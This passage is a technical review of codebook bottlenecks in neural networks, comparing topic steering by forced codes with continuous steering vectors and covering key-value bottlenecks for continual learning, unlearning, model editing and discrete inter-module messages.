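These large effects came from small changes to the model. The 95% for football came from controlling eight of the model's 384 heads. In the weaker setting, the football codes made up only 18 of the 3,072 codes active for each token.

Tamkin and colleagues describe the weaker setting as activating a single code in each codebook, but when a head contains several codes for the topic, each one replaces one of the head's eight codes. The 18 video-game codes are in four heads, so on average they replace four or five codes per head. The 17 song codes are spread over 11 heads and replace one or two in each. Video games also had the largest increase in this setting (52.5 percentage points) and songs the smallest (12.5). Some of the difference between topics may therefore come from how many codes were replaced in each head.

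For the one-layer *TinyStories* model they report only the weaker setting, which was often enough:

| Topic | No steering | Steered | Topic codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 2.5% | 100% | 16 |
| Slide | 2.5% | 95.0% | 12 |
| Flower | 0% | 90.0% | 8 |
| Baby | 0% | 90.0% | 15 |
| Princess | 40.0% | 87.5% | 14 |
| Friend | 42.5% | 75.0% | 9 |
| Dragon | 2.5% | 65.0% | 8 |

One likely reason is that a one-layer model has no other attention layers that keep adding information about the original topic.

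The codes are on from the first token, but the topic often appears only many words later, at a point where it fits. The model also still responds to the prompt. Given the prompt "The team won", the unsteered Wikipedia model wrote about motor racing, but with the song codes on, it wrote that the team won a Grammy for a gospel album.

Tamkin and colleagues also steered the gender of pronouns, but their ICML abstract gives no success rates. Pronouns would make a useful second test because they are easy to count. Changing "he" to "she" should also leave the rest of a story intact, so unwanted changes would be easier to notice than when the topic changes.

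### Keywords, small samples and incoherent stories

Tamkin and colleagues counted a text as being on topic if it contained certain keywords. For video games the only keyword was "game", which would also match a report of a football game. The keywords for the princess topic were "prince", "crown", "king" and "castle". The list omits "princess" itself, so the search presumably matches parts of words. If so, "king" would also match "looking", and the film keyword "media" would match "immediately". Such accidental matches may be why some topics scored so high without steering. They add noise but can't explain the large increases, since they should be about as common in steered texts as in unsteered ones.

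The samples were small, apparently 40 texts per condition, since all 26 percentages in the two tables are multiples of 2.5. With 80 texts, about half of the percentages should have fallen between those multiples. At 40 texts, the 47.5% for football has a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 62%, which is still clearly above the 7.5% without steering. In the weaker setting, the increases for films (from 11 texts to 17) and songs (from 8 to 13) are too small to rule out chance, but all four increases in the stronger setting are far too large to be due to chance.

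A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody scored the texts for fluency, so a text that repeated the word "fire" a hundred times would have counted as a success. Tamkin and colleagues write that the model introduces topics in a largely natural way, but they also describe the steered *TinyStories* samples as "often incoherent". One is about a cake that wants to escape and explore the world. Another starts as a story about a bird called Tweety and abruptly becomes one about a princess, who says she wants to be a princess. The one unsteered sample they print, about a trip to buy apples, makes more sense, but a single example is too little to show how much damage the steering did.

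The researchers also chose the codes by hand. This is reasonable if the only goal is to steer, but it doesn't show how often a code that looks right works. The seven children's topics and four Wikipedia topics may be ones for which good codes were easy to find.

Tamkin and colleagues also argue that codes are more convenient because a code is either on or off, so the user doesn't have to try many strengths at each layer, as with a steering vector. Their own results weaken this argument, since going from the weaker to the stronger setting doubled the success rate for football and more than doubled it for films and songs. The number of copies, $j$, is a strength that can take any whole value from 1 to 8, and the user can also choose how many heads to change.

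Eight copies of one code can also add up to a much larger vector than a head normally outputs. If eight different codes each had length 1 and were perpendicular, their sum would have length $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$, whereas eight copies of one code would have length 8. A head selects codes that are all similar to the same activation, so they probably point in similar directions, which makes the real difference smaller. The user can still control the vector's length by choosing the number of copies, although training sets the length of each copy.

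### Adding a continuous vector

Continuous steering leaves the model's weights alone and adds a vector $w$ to the activation at one or more layers:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

The user chooses the steering vector's strength $\alpha$. In activation addition, the best-known early version of this method, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting prompts and subtracts one set of activations from the other to get the vector.

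Using many examples gives a more reliable vector. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation for texts without a concept from the average for texts with it. Suppose two texts about weddings have the activations (3, 2) and (5, 2), and two other texts have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so the difference is (3, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling it to length 1. With $\alpha = 2$, steering changes an activation of (1, 2) to (3, 2), which matches the first wedding text.

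With $\alpha = 20$ it becomes (21, 2), which is unlike anything in the examples. Later layers rescale their input, so the proportions matter more than the absolute sizes. The second number, which held everything unrelated to weddings, was originally the larger of the two and is now less than a tenth of the first. This shows in simplified form how strong steering damages fluency, because the added vector overwhelms the information the model needs to write a sensible sentence.

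Sparse autoencoders supply ready-made vectors, since each feature has a direction. The user can add the direction in the same way or hold the feature at a fixed strength. If the feature has strength $z$ and direction $d$, holding it at $\alpha$ gives

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z)\,d$$

If a feature is already at 30, setting it to 100 therefore adds only 70 times its direction. This is closer to switching a code on, because it brings the feature to the same level at every token. Unlike a forced code, it leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the autoencoder can't reconstruct.

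In a research note from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Conmy and Nanda compared SAE features with steering vectors on GPT-2 XL. A single SAE feature for anger did better than an existing anger steering vector on one measure and no worse on the other. For weddings, the results were mixed, and rebuilding the steering vector from SAE features made it slightly worse.

### How well continuous steering works

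Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare such methods. It covers two layers in each of two instruction-following models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept has 144 training examples. Half are responses from GPT-4o mini that include the concept, and half are ordinary responses from the Gemma model itself. A steering vector made from these examples might therefore also pick up differences in style between GPT-4o mini and Gemma.

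To test steering, they gave the model everyday instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. A language model then rated each response from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether the concept was present, whether the response followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/\text{concept} + 1/\text{instruction} + 1/\text{fluency}}$$

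and is 0 if any rating is 0. A response with a perfect concept rating of 2 but only 1 for each of the others scores 1.2. A fluent response that ignores the concept scores 0, and so does gibberish full of the right keywords. For each concept, they used five instructions to pick the strength and five others to test it.

Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Of the methods that change activations, only ReFT-r1, a new method that trains a single vector both to detect a concept and to steer towards it, was competitive with these. SAEs did worse than both ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means, even though the concepts came from descriptions of SAE features, so in principle the SAEs had a feature for each one.

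A later reply disputes the result for SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that many feature descriptions were wrong, since language models had written them. They matched features to the tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to Stack Exchange posts. For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and predicted the tag if this share exceeded a threshold. They removed rare tags, as well as features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag matches.

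Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each SAE feature. They tried 20 strengths per feature, from 100 to 575, with 20 instructions at each strength. According to them, AxBench used the same strength for all SAE features.

With these changes, SAEs scored almost as high on AxBench as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training only small added matrices. They still scored below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting has an unfair advantage, because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. That is true, but anyone who wants to control such a model can also use that training.

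The reply shows that SAE steering can work much better than AxBench suggested, but it covers only tags for which the pipeline found a good feature. AxBench tested every method on concepts chosen in advance, as they are for a user who wants to steer toward a particular concept. It is also hard to tell from the overall score how much of the improvement came from better features rather than better steering strengths.

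The topic results for codebook models resemble only the first of AxBench's three ratings, and by that measure alone, stronger steering nearly always looks better. The 95% for football could come from fluent articles or badly damaged ones, which would get very different AxBench scores.

### What counts as equal strength

To compare two kinds of steering fairly, someone has to decide when they are equally strong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, show that this decision can change the conclusion. ("Codes" in their title means the strengths that an SAE assigns to its features, and not entries in a codebook.)

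The experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in grammar, so that one should continue with "is" and the other with "are". For a small group of SAE features, the intervention added the difference between the two sentences' feature strengths to the model's activations for one sentence. It succeeded if the model then gave the other sentence's verb the higher probability.

An activation can have more than one reasonable set of feature strengths. Zhang and colleagues compared the strengths from the SAE's encoder with a second set that fitted the activations at least as well. The two sets give slightly different vectors, so the researchers rescaled the second vector to be as strong as the first. Strength can be matched by the vectors' length or by their effect on the model's output, measured by how far the next-token probabilities move.

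On 304 new inputs to a Llama model, the original vector succeeded 175 times. When matched to it by length, the second vector failed in 11 of those cases and succeeded in one where the original had failed. When matched by effect, the two vectors succeeded on the same inputs, and the average difference between their effects on the verb preference fell from 0.181 to 0.021.

Matching by effect isn't always best. In a small test with "himself" and "herself", matching the vectors' lengths separately at each token gave the closest agreement. Matching by effect also uses the outputs that the researcher wants to compare, so some agreement is built in. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat it as a way to find remaining differences, not as a practical steering method.

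The differences in this study are small because the two vectors were already similar, but eight copies of a code and a difference-in-means vector could differ much more in length and effect. A claim that one steers better than the other would mean little without the strength at which each was used.

### Codes and vectors compared

For a chosen concept, a steering vector is easier to obtain than a set of codes. The texts for one AxBench concept cost less than a cent to generate, and difference-in-means needs only two averages. With codes, the user has to search the codebooks, and training may not have produced a code for the concept. Many codes in the larger model have no clear meaning, and the codes for a topic can be spread over several heads.

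A better search method could narrow this gap. Tamkin and colleagues required a topic code to be on for more than half of a passage. This rule is a special case of the method that Jørgensen and Hansen applied to SAE features, with the threshold fixed at 50%. Jørgensen and Hansen's method uses only whether a feature is active, so it would work for codes without modification and could replace much of the manual selection.

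The user of a codebook has to search for codes but gets a sensible starting strength, because one copy of a code has the size at which the model normally uses it. The strength of a continuous vector can be any number, and a good value for one feature or layer may be useless for another. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 responses per feature to choose the strength. With codes, the user would still have to tune it, but would have only eight values of $j$ to try if every head gets the same one.

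When $k = 1$, as in the state-machine test, switching a code on keeps each block's output within the states the model has seen in training, since every code comes from a finite list. When $k$ is larger, the model has seen each individual code, but it may not have seen their sum. The layer never selects the same code twice, so eight copies of a code can't occur naturally. Even a single forced code can produce a combination that no activation would select, as in the example with four codes. A continuous vector can go much further outside the normal range, but at low strength it may stay closer to it than eight copies of a code do.

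The kind of feature may also affect how natural the forced state is. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs in which a fifth of the features had to stay similar from one token to the next. In tests with 30 features, steering with these more stable features gave a better trade-off between success and coherence than steering with ordinary SAE features. Ordinary features needed precise tuning because they had no effect at low strengths and often made the model repeat the same tokens at high strengths. The more stable features worked over a wider range of strengths.

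Bhalla and colleagues explain this by noting that people usually steer by turning a feature on for a whole text. That is normal for a topic feature but very unusual for one that represents, say, the end of a sentence. The topic codes in the codebook models were chosen by a rule that required them to be on for more than half of a passage, so they are also stable. This may be why the topic appeared in suitable places and did not simply take over the next word. If so, ordinary SAE features chosen by the same rule might do about as well, and the success of topic codes would owe less to their being on-or-off.

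Forcing a code removes whatever it replaces, whereas adding a steering vector removes nothing, although a strong vector overwhelms everything else in the activation. With $j = 1$, the forced code replaces only the weakest match, which probably matters little. With $j = 8$, the head no longer passes on anything about the current text, so any grammatical work it did is lost at every token. Only a few heads are affected, and other components may partly make up for the loss. With either method, a direction that represents several things will bring all of them into the text. Tamkin and colleagues did not test whether forcing topic codes changed anything besides the topic.

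The largest practical difference is that steering vectors work on an existing model, while codes require fine-tuning the whole model. SAEs need training, but researchers have published them for several popular models. The codebooks also make the model slower and less accurate, even when it isn't being steered. Steering alone would hardly justify these drawbacks unless codes turned out to steer much better than vectors.

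### An experiment that would settle the comparison

No published experiment appears to steer the same model with both codes and continuous vectors. Tamkin and colleagues discuss steering vectors but don't test them. AxBench doesn't include codebook models, and the models it tests are much larger than Tamkin's and trained to follow instructions, so scores from one study can't be applied to the other.

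The released models would be enough for a direct test, which could use the 410-million-parameter Wikipedia model with attention codebooks and the same Pythia model fine-tuned on Wikipedia without them. According to the software's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, users can force codes to be always on or turn a codebook layer off. Turning the codebooks off would not replace the second model, because the first model's fine-tuned weights have adapted to receiving codes.

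The researchers would first fix a list of topics, including some for which nobody has yet found a code. They would use the same labelled passages to choose the codes and to compute difference-in-means vectors. They could then compare these conditions:

| Model | Intervention | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| With codebooks | Topic codes, with $j$ from 1 to 8 | How well codes steer at each strength |
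| With codebooks | Randomly chosen codes in the same heads | How much damage comes from replacing codes at all |
| With codebooks | Difference-in-means vector added to the residual stream | Whether codes beat vectors on the same model |
| Without codebooks | Difference-in-means vector | Whether vectors work better without a bottleneck |
| Without codebooks | The topic codes' own vectors, $W_O c_t$ | Whether the steering needs the codebook or only its directions |
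| Both | An opening sentence about the topic | Whether either method beats a simple prompt |

The fifth condition depends on how similar the two models still are. They started from the same weights but were fine-tuned separately, so a failure would be hard to interpret. A success would be more informative, because it would mean that someone could find directions with the codebook model and use them to steer the faster, more accurate model.

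Each text would need separate ratings for topic, fluency and fit with the prompt, as in AxBench. Researchers should test every method over its full range of strengths and plot fluency against topic success. One method is clearly better if its texts are more fluent at every level of topic success. If researchers compare the methods at a single strength, they would need to do so twice, matching strength once by vector length and once by effect on the output, to see whether the conclusion depends on how they match it.

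Reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points, such as 45% against 55%, takes about 400 texts per condition, so forty would be too few. The texts are short and the models small, so most of the work would be rating the results.

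## Bottlenecks with separate keys and values

In a codebook transformer, the vector that the layer compares with an activation is also the vector it passes on. Training a code to improve its output can therefore also change which activations select it. This is a problem for a network that has to keep learning without forgetting, because an update for new data can change which codes old inputs select. Träuble, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck*, replace each code with a key vector, which the model compares with its input, and a value vector, which it passes on. They fix the keys in advance and train only the values.

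### From an image to a prediction

Träuble and colleagues designed the bottleneck for image classification and placed it after a pretrained network, not inside its layers. This network, the encoder, stays frozen and turns an image into a vector $z$. A set of $H$ fixed random matrices $R_h$ projects $z$ into $H$ much shorter vectors, and each of these has its own codebook. In each codebook the model finds the key nearest to the projected vector and looks up the value paired with it. It then averages the $H$ values and applies softmax:

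$$i_h = \operatorname{argmin}_j \lVert R_h z - k_{h,j} \rVert_2, \qquad p = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} v_{h,i_h}\Big)$$

The main experiments used 256 codebooks with 4,096 pairs each. Each key had 14 numbers, and each value had ten, one score for each class. The values give the model about 10.5 million trainable numbers. An ordinary linear classifier on an encoder output of 2,048 numbers has about 20,000, and every image uses all of them.

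Suppose a model with two codebooks sorts images into two classes, and an image selects the values (2, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (1, 0.5), which softmax turns into probabilities of 62% and 38%. If the first class is correct, a gradient step with a learning rate of 1 changes the two values to (2.19, −0.19) and (0.19, 0.81) and leaves every other value in both codebooks unchanged.

Choosing the nearest key still has no gradient, but nothing before that choice needs training, so the model doesn't need the straight-through estimator. Before training on the task, Träuble and colleagues place the keys with moving-average updates and relocate any key that too few inputs select. This requires only the encoder's outputs for a set of images, not labels. They then freeze the keys, so a given image always selects the same ones. If the keys kept moving, an old image could select a key whose value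 had been trained for something else. With frozen keys, the model can forget an old class only where images of new classes select the same keys as images of the old class.

### Eight classes, two at a time

Träuble and colleagues first demonstrate this with points in a square that belong to eight well-separated classes. Training has four stages, each with 1,000 steps on 100 examples from two new classes, and earlier classes don't return. A linear classifier and a small network with 32 hidden neurons both overfit to the latest classes, because each step changes weights that all predictions share.

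The bottleneck version used one codebook of 400 key-value pairs, with no encoder or projection. The keys were random points in the square, which had sides of length 1, and each value had eight numbers. Each key covered a patch roughly 0.05 wide, so few patches contained points from two classes. The second stage changed the values in its own patches and left those from the first stage unchanged. After four stages the model could still classify all eight classes, and every pair that no point had selected could be deleted.

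A version with 20 codebooks of 20 key-value pairs each, using random projections, worked just as well. The 20 keys in each codebook divide the square only coarsely, but combining the selections from all 20 codebooks locates a point much more precisely.

### What the theorem covers

Träuble and colleagues also prove a bound on the model's error when its inputs change after training. They assume that the loss has a maximum and that the change affects the inputs but not their correct labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the $n$ training examples,

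$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{training loss} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2e/\delta)}{n}} + B + G$$

Here $B$ measures how much the change in the inputs raises the loss. $G$ grows with the flexibility of the model, but disappears in models with the bottleneck. This is because inputs with the same keys get the same prediction, so two inputs that share their keys and label have the same loss.

If every changed input still selects its original keys, $B$ is zero as well. The model looks up the same values and makes the same prediction. In the square, moving a point by 0.01 would usually leave it nearest to the same key. A test with noisy images is consistent with this, since accuracy hardly changed until the noise made the images nearly unrecognizable.

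The theorem is less informative about forgetting, because it takes the training loss as given and doesn't show that training in stages will reach a low one. The constant $c$ also grows with the number of combinations of keys and labels. With 256 codebooks, nearly every image may have its own combination, and the bound could then be too loose to be useful. Lowering the upper bound also doesn't guarantee a lower error. The better argument that the bottleneck reduces forgetting is that training doesn't change unselected values.

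### Results on images

The main test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classes arrive two at a time, and the model goes through each pair 2,000 times. It can't store old images, and nothing signals when the classes change. Träuble and colleagues placed the keys using other image collections, then tried five encoders:

| Encoder | Pretraining | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
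| ViT-B/32 | CLIP (images with captions) | 91.3% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet with labels | 81.5% |
| ConvMixer | Small ImageNet images | 77.3% |
| ResNet50, double width | SwAV (no labels) | 66.3% |
| ResNet50 | DINO (no labels) | 62.5% |

SDMLP, a method Bricken and colleagues developed at about the same time, reached 71% with the same ConvMixer encoder. Two other methods had higher published scores. Träuble and colleagues excluded one because it needs information about when the classes change. The other had been trained with only one pass through each stage. When Träuble and colleagues trained it with 2,000 passes per stage, it eventually stopped learning new classes.

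The 29-point range in the table comes from the encoders, since the bottleneck is essentially the same in every row. The method protects what it learns from the encoder's features, but it can't improve features that separate the classes poorly.

For each encoder, the bottleneck ended up about as accurate as when it trained on all ten classes together. The values it learned in the two cases differed by only 2 to 3%. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes in 500 stages, it reached 49.0% accuracy, compared with 49.9% when all classes were available at once. The order of the data therefore has very little effect on accuracy. Träuble and colleagues report that the bottleneck itself slightly lowers performance, and a plain linear classifier can do better if it sees all the classes together.

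Keys with about 8 to 12 dimensions worked best. Images from different classes are more likely to share a key if it has fewer dimensions, while spreading keys over a space with more dimensions takes more data. Adding pairs or codebooks raised accuracy, although using a quarter as many pairs lowered it only a little. With 256 pairs or fewer per codebook, training in stages began to give different results from training on everything at once, probably because more classes had to share keys.

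### A version for small language models

Diera, Galke and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Learning for Small Language Models with a Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck*, attached the bottleneck to BERT, a language model that encodes text instead of generating it. BERT produces a vector for every token, so they had to decide where to combine the tokens. They compared 12 variants, which differed in three main ways:

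- The model can combine the token vectors before the bottleneck or after it, either by averaging or by using only BERT's special classification token.
- It can split the text's representation along each token's vector or along the sequence of tokens.
- A trained linear layer can make the prediction, or the model can simply average the values and apply softmax.

They tested the variants on news articles in eight classes (R8) and newsgroup posts in 20 (20ng), with all classes available from the start. The bottleneck rows below split each token's vector:

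| Accuracy (%) | R8 | 20ng |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, all weights fine-tuned | 98.0 | 84.1 |
| Frozen BERT, linear classifier | 95.9 | 72.1 |
| Bottleneck, averaging after it, trained layer | 96.0 | 77.8 |
| Bottleneck, averaging after it, softmax only | 94.2 | 73.5 |
| Bottleneck, averaging before it, trained layer | 91.5 | 53.6 |

The best variant loses 2 points on R8 and about 6 on 20ng compared with full fine-tuning. Some of this loss comes from freezing BERT, since the bottleneck beats a linear classifier on the same frozen features. Averaging the tokens before the bottleneck is much worse, probably because the blended tokens can no longer be matched to different keys. RoBERTa and DistilBERT also did best when averaging came after the bottleneck.

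Diera and colleagues then trained on sequences of tasks: sentiment in ten kinds of product reviews, ten pairs of newsgroups, and four different language tasks. They compared the bottleneck with four established methods. EWC limits changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, OWM restricts the direction of updates, DER++ replays stored examples, and CTR adds modules to the network. The bottleneck rows are for the softmax-only variant and differ in the text used to place the keys.

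| Accuracy (%) | Reviews | Newsgroups | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT, no special method | 87.4 | 96.4 | 71.9 |
| EWC | 86.2 | 96.8 | 66.5 |
| OWM | 86.1 | 88.8 | 67.5 |
| DER++ | 84.3 | 59.7 | 70.6 |
| CTR | 88.7 | 95.5 | 72.7 |
| Bottleneck, keys from all tasks | 83.9 | 97.1 | 69.7 |
| Bottleneck, keys from Wikipedia | 82.1 | 96.3 | 68.8 |
| Bottleneck, keys refitted for each task | 81.0 | 59.7 | 58.1 |

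The keys have to stay fixed, because refitting them before each new task lowered the score on the newsgroups by 37 points (last row). Keys from Wikipedia were nearly as good as keys from the tasks' own text, so a user doesn't need to know the tasks in advance.

However, frozen BERT roughly matches or beats the bottleneck in all three columns without any protection against forgetting. In the last two columns, the model is told which task each text belongs to and has a separate output layer for each task, which removes most of the difficulty. On the reviews, the bottleneck does worse than every other method that keeps its keys or features fixed. Diera and colleagues suggest that storing knowledge in separate values also keeps what the model learns about one product from helping with another.

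The bottleneck's advantage appears when the model has one output layer and no information about the task. On R8, with one new class per stage, it reached 81.9% with Wikipedia keys, compared with 16.7% for DER++ and 3.4% for frozen BERT. The result on R52, a version with 52 classes, is less impressive. The bottleneck's best final score was 47.8%, compared with 35.8% for DER++, but frozen BERT briefly scored 42% right after stages that probably included the most common class. With Wikipedia keys, the bottleneck's accuracy also fell from 36% to 10% partway through before recovering to 45%. Accuracy wouldn't have dropped like this if the values for old classes had stayed intact, so many classes probably shared keys.

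Training is fast. One pass over a set of reviews took 4.7 seconds, compared with 4.4 for frozen BERT, 26 for DER++ and 487 for CTR. Using Wikipedia text to place the keys took another 469 seconds, about as long as 100 passes, but the same keys can be used for many tasks.

### Deleting and correcting knowledge

If different classes use different pairs, deleting a class's pairs should make the model forget that class. In *Low Compute Unlearning via Sparse Representations*, Shah, Träuble and colleagues (2023) recorded which pairs the images of one class selected and blocked the most frequent ones, so those images had to use their next-nearest keys. On CIFAR-10 with the CLIP encoder, blocking 180,000 pairs reduced accuracy on that class from 96.5% to zero, while accuracy on the other nine rose from 92.6% to 92.9%. The procedure needs no training, but the frozen encoder may still contain information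 about the deleted class.

Those 180,000 pairs are 17% of the total. If ten classes divided the pairs evenly without sharing, each would have at most 10%, so other classes probably used some of the blocked pairs too. Blocking them does little harm to the other classes because each prediction averages 256 values.

GRACE, from *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), uses a related design inside a transformer to correct a language model's mistakes one at a time. When the model makes an error, GRACE stores the activation entering a chosen layer as a key and trains a value that leads to the right answer. Each key has a radius. If an activation falls within that radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the layer runs as usual. If a new error is close to an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius. If the answer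 differs, GRACE shrinks the radius and adds a key.

After GRACE made 1,000 corrections to a small question-answering model, the model's F1 score on the corrected questions was 0.96, while its score on the original test fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. GRACE needed 137 keys for these corrections, but 1,341 keys for 1,392 corrections to GPT-2 XL, because each of those taught the model a different sentence. Most activations bypass the codebook, so GRACE protects the original model well but doesn't describe its internal state as a list of codes.

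### Selecting a few values isn't always enough

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a memory layer, which is similar to the key-value bottleneck but larger. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this layer replaces one MLP block with a lookup among a million key-value pairs. For each token, it retrieves 32 pairs in each of four lookups and takes a weighted sum of their values. Pretraining updates the keys along with the rest of the model.

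Training every value that new text selected still caused forgetting. Some values have general uses, such as helping with grammar, and almost any text selects them. Lin and colleagues therefore updated only values that the new text used often and ordinary text used rarely. A value's score is its share of the selections in the current batch, multiplied by

$$\log \frac{|B|+1}{b_i+1}$$

where $|B|$ is the number of background batches and $b_i$ is how many of them used value $i$. Suppose two values are equally common in the new text, but one appears in 900 of 1,000 background batches and the other in nine. The factor is 0.1 for the first and 4.6 for the second, so the rarer value scores about 44 times higher.

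After the model learned 1,000 trivia facts in this way, its F1 score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% for full fine-tuning and 71% for LoRA. The methods used different optimizers, but Lin and colleagues report that their method also caused less forgetting when all used the same one.

In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion parameters. This model also forgot less than it did with full fine-tuning, though the best rule for choosing values depended on the dataset.

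### Whether people can interpret the keys

Nobody appears to have tested whether people can interpret the keys of the discrete key-value bottleneck. Träuble and colleagues examined how well the keys cover the encoder's outputs and how often the model uses them, but not what the images that select the same key have in common. With the ResNet50 encoder, about 28% of the keys were never selected in training. Most of the others were selected between 10,000 and 150,000 times over 2,000 passes, or 5 to 75 images each.

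The values are easier to interpret than the keys, at least when the model only averages them, because each value contains the scores it adds to the classes. The keys are less likely to be interpretable because a random projection mixes all the encoder's features, so images that are close together in one projection may have little else in common. Shah and colleagues found by deleting pairs that a class depends on particular groups of them, but a group of 180,000 pairs can separate classes without any single key having a clear meaning.

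In a study of a related design, Lin and colleagues found that the values important for a fact were often used at the boundaries of names, and that a fact typically involved 100 to 500 values. *MemoryLLM* (2026) treats MLP blocks as key-value memories and reports that tokens using similar keys form recognizable clusters, such as punctuation marks, personal names and places. These memories use graded weights and have no random projections, so the findings may not apply to vector-quantized bottlenecks.

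A simple, direct test would be to show people a mix of images that select a key and images that don't, and see whether they can tell which is which. For text, researchers could adapt a method from *MoME* (2026), which measures whether two uses of a word select more similar memory entries when the word has the same meaning in both.

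## Discrete messages between modules of a network

Codebooks can also restrict the messages that the modules of a network send each other. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2021) proposed that such networks would generalize better to new situations if every message came from one shared codebook.

Liu and colleagues compare discrete messages to words. Two people who have met different cats may have different ideas of what a cat is, but they can still talk about cats because they share the word. The researchers expected a shared codebook to leave modules with fewer messages to learn, let them reuse familiar codes in new situations, and make it easier to replace one module with another.

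### From a vector to a few codes

The method cuts a message $h$ into $G$ equal segments, replaces each segment with the nearest of $L$ codes, and joins the results:

$$q(h) = [e_{o_1}, e_{o_2}, \dots, e_{o_G}], \qquad o_i = \operatorname{argmin}_j \lVert s_i - e_j \rVert$$

This resembles the grouped codebooks in language models, except that all segments use the same codebook. With $L$ codes and $G$ segments, there are $L^G$ possible messages. The paper's example is the sentence "John owns a car", which has 15 characters. An alphabet of 30 characters allows about $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ strings of that length, the same as the number of 15-segment messages from a codebook of 30 codes.

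With $G = 2$ and the four codes (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), there are 16 possible messages. The vector (0.9, 0.2, −0.8, 0.3) splits into (0.9, 0.2), which is nearest to (1, 0), and (−0.8, 0.3), which is nearest to (−1, 0). The receiving module gets (1, 0, −1, 0). It would get the same message from (1.1, −0.1, −1.2, 0.1), so it doesn't have to learn to ignore the difference between the two vectors.

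The vector (5, 4, −0.8, 0.3) may be unlike anything in training, but it becomes (1, 1, −1, 0), which is made of familiar codes. The message may still be wrong, and with many segments, the combination of codes may be new even though each code is familiar.

Adding segments increases the number of possible messages much faster than adding codes does. One segment with 16 codes carries at most 4 bits. Doubling the codebook size raises this limit to 5 bits, while doubling the number of segments raises it to 8.

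Training follows VQ-VAE, with a gradient copied past the quantization step, a codebook loss and a commitment loss. The codes are initialized with k-means. Liu and colleagues found that this method worked better than Gumbel-softmax on one task.

### Where the codebook goes in three kinds of network

In a transformer, the modules are the token positions, and attention carries the messages between them. Liu and colleagues quantized the attention output in the last two layers:

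$$x \leftarrow x + q(\text{MultiHeadAttention}(x))$$

The codebook comes after the output projection, so it handles all the heads together. Tamkin and colleagues' codebook transformers quantize each head separately.

The second network, called recurrent independent mechanisms (RIMs), reads a sequence step by step. It has six modules, of which four are active at each step. If $\hat z_i$ is a module's state after it reads the input and $h_i$ is what it then collects from the other modules through attention, its new state is

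$$z_i = \hat z_i + q(h_i)$$

A graph network represents each object in a scene as a node. For every pair of objects it computes a vector $\epsilon_{ij}$, and it uses the sum of these vectors to predict how an object's state $\zeta_i$ changes after an action $a_i$:

$$\Delta \zeta_i = f\Big(\zeta_i,\; a_i,\; q\Big(\sum_{j \neq i} \epsilon_{ij}\Big)\Big)$$

All three networks combine the contributions of several senders before quantizing them, so a code describes the total a module receives, unlike a word that one speaker says to another. Quantizing each $\epsilon_{ij}$ before the sum would be closer to speech, but it gave significantly worse results that varied a lot between runs. In RIMs, quantizing the inputs or the state updates helped on one task, though much less than quantizing the messages.

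### Results on changed data

Liu and colleagues compared each network with the same network without quantization, using test data that differed from the training data:

| Task | Network | Training data | Changed test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how shapes move when pushed on a 5 × 5 grid | Graph | Five objects | Three or two objects |
| Predict the motion of three interacting balls | Graph | Radius 3 | Radius 2 |
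| Predict movement in eight Atari games | Graph | Play from frame 50 | Play from frame 150, in another version of the game |
| Add numbers that come before a long gap | RIMs | Gap of 500 steps | Gap of 1,000 steps |
| Recognize handwritten digits pixel by pixel | RIMs | 14 × 14 pixels | Other resolutions |

They report better results with quantization on the changed data in all five tasks. The improvement for digits was moderate and clearest on the images that differed most from the training data.

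For the Atari games, the score is the share of cases in which the predicted state is the candidate closest to the true one. Quantization raised the average score over the eight games from 0.48 to 0.52, with increases from 0.14 to 0.30 for Pong and from 0.20 to 0.29 for Alien. The paper reports six improvements as statistically significant, but only five have p-values below 0.05. One of the five, with a p-value of 0.044, would not remain significant after a correction for testing eight games.

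The transformer had to answer questions about coloured shapes in Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of simple generated images:

| Accuracy (%) | One object | Two objects | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quantization | 97.8 | 76.0 | 57.3 |
| $G = 1$ | 98.5 | 80.5 | 58.5 |
| $G = 8$ | 98.8 | 88.0 | 62.7 |
| $G = 16$ | 98.0 | 84.0 | 61.3 |

The gains are largest for questions about several objects, where the model has to combine information from different positions. This fits the idea that quantization improves communication. However, the test images were of the same kind as the training images, so the only transformer experiment doesn't test generalization to new situations. Accuracy on two-object questions also varied by 7.5 points between runs with $G = 1$, compared with 0.8 with $G = 8$.

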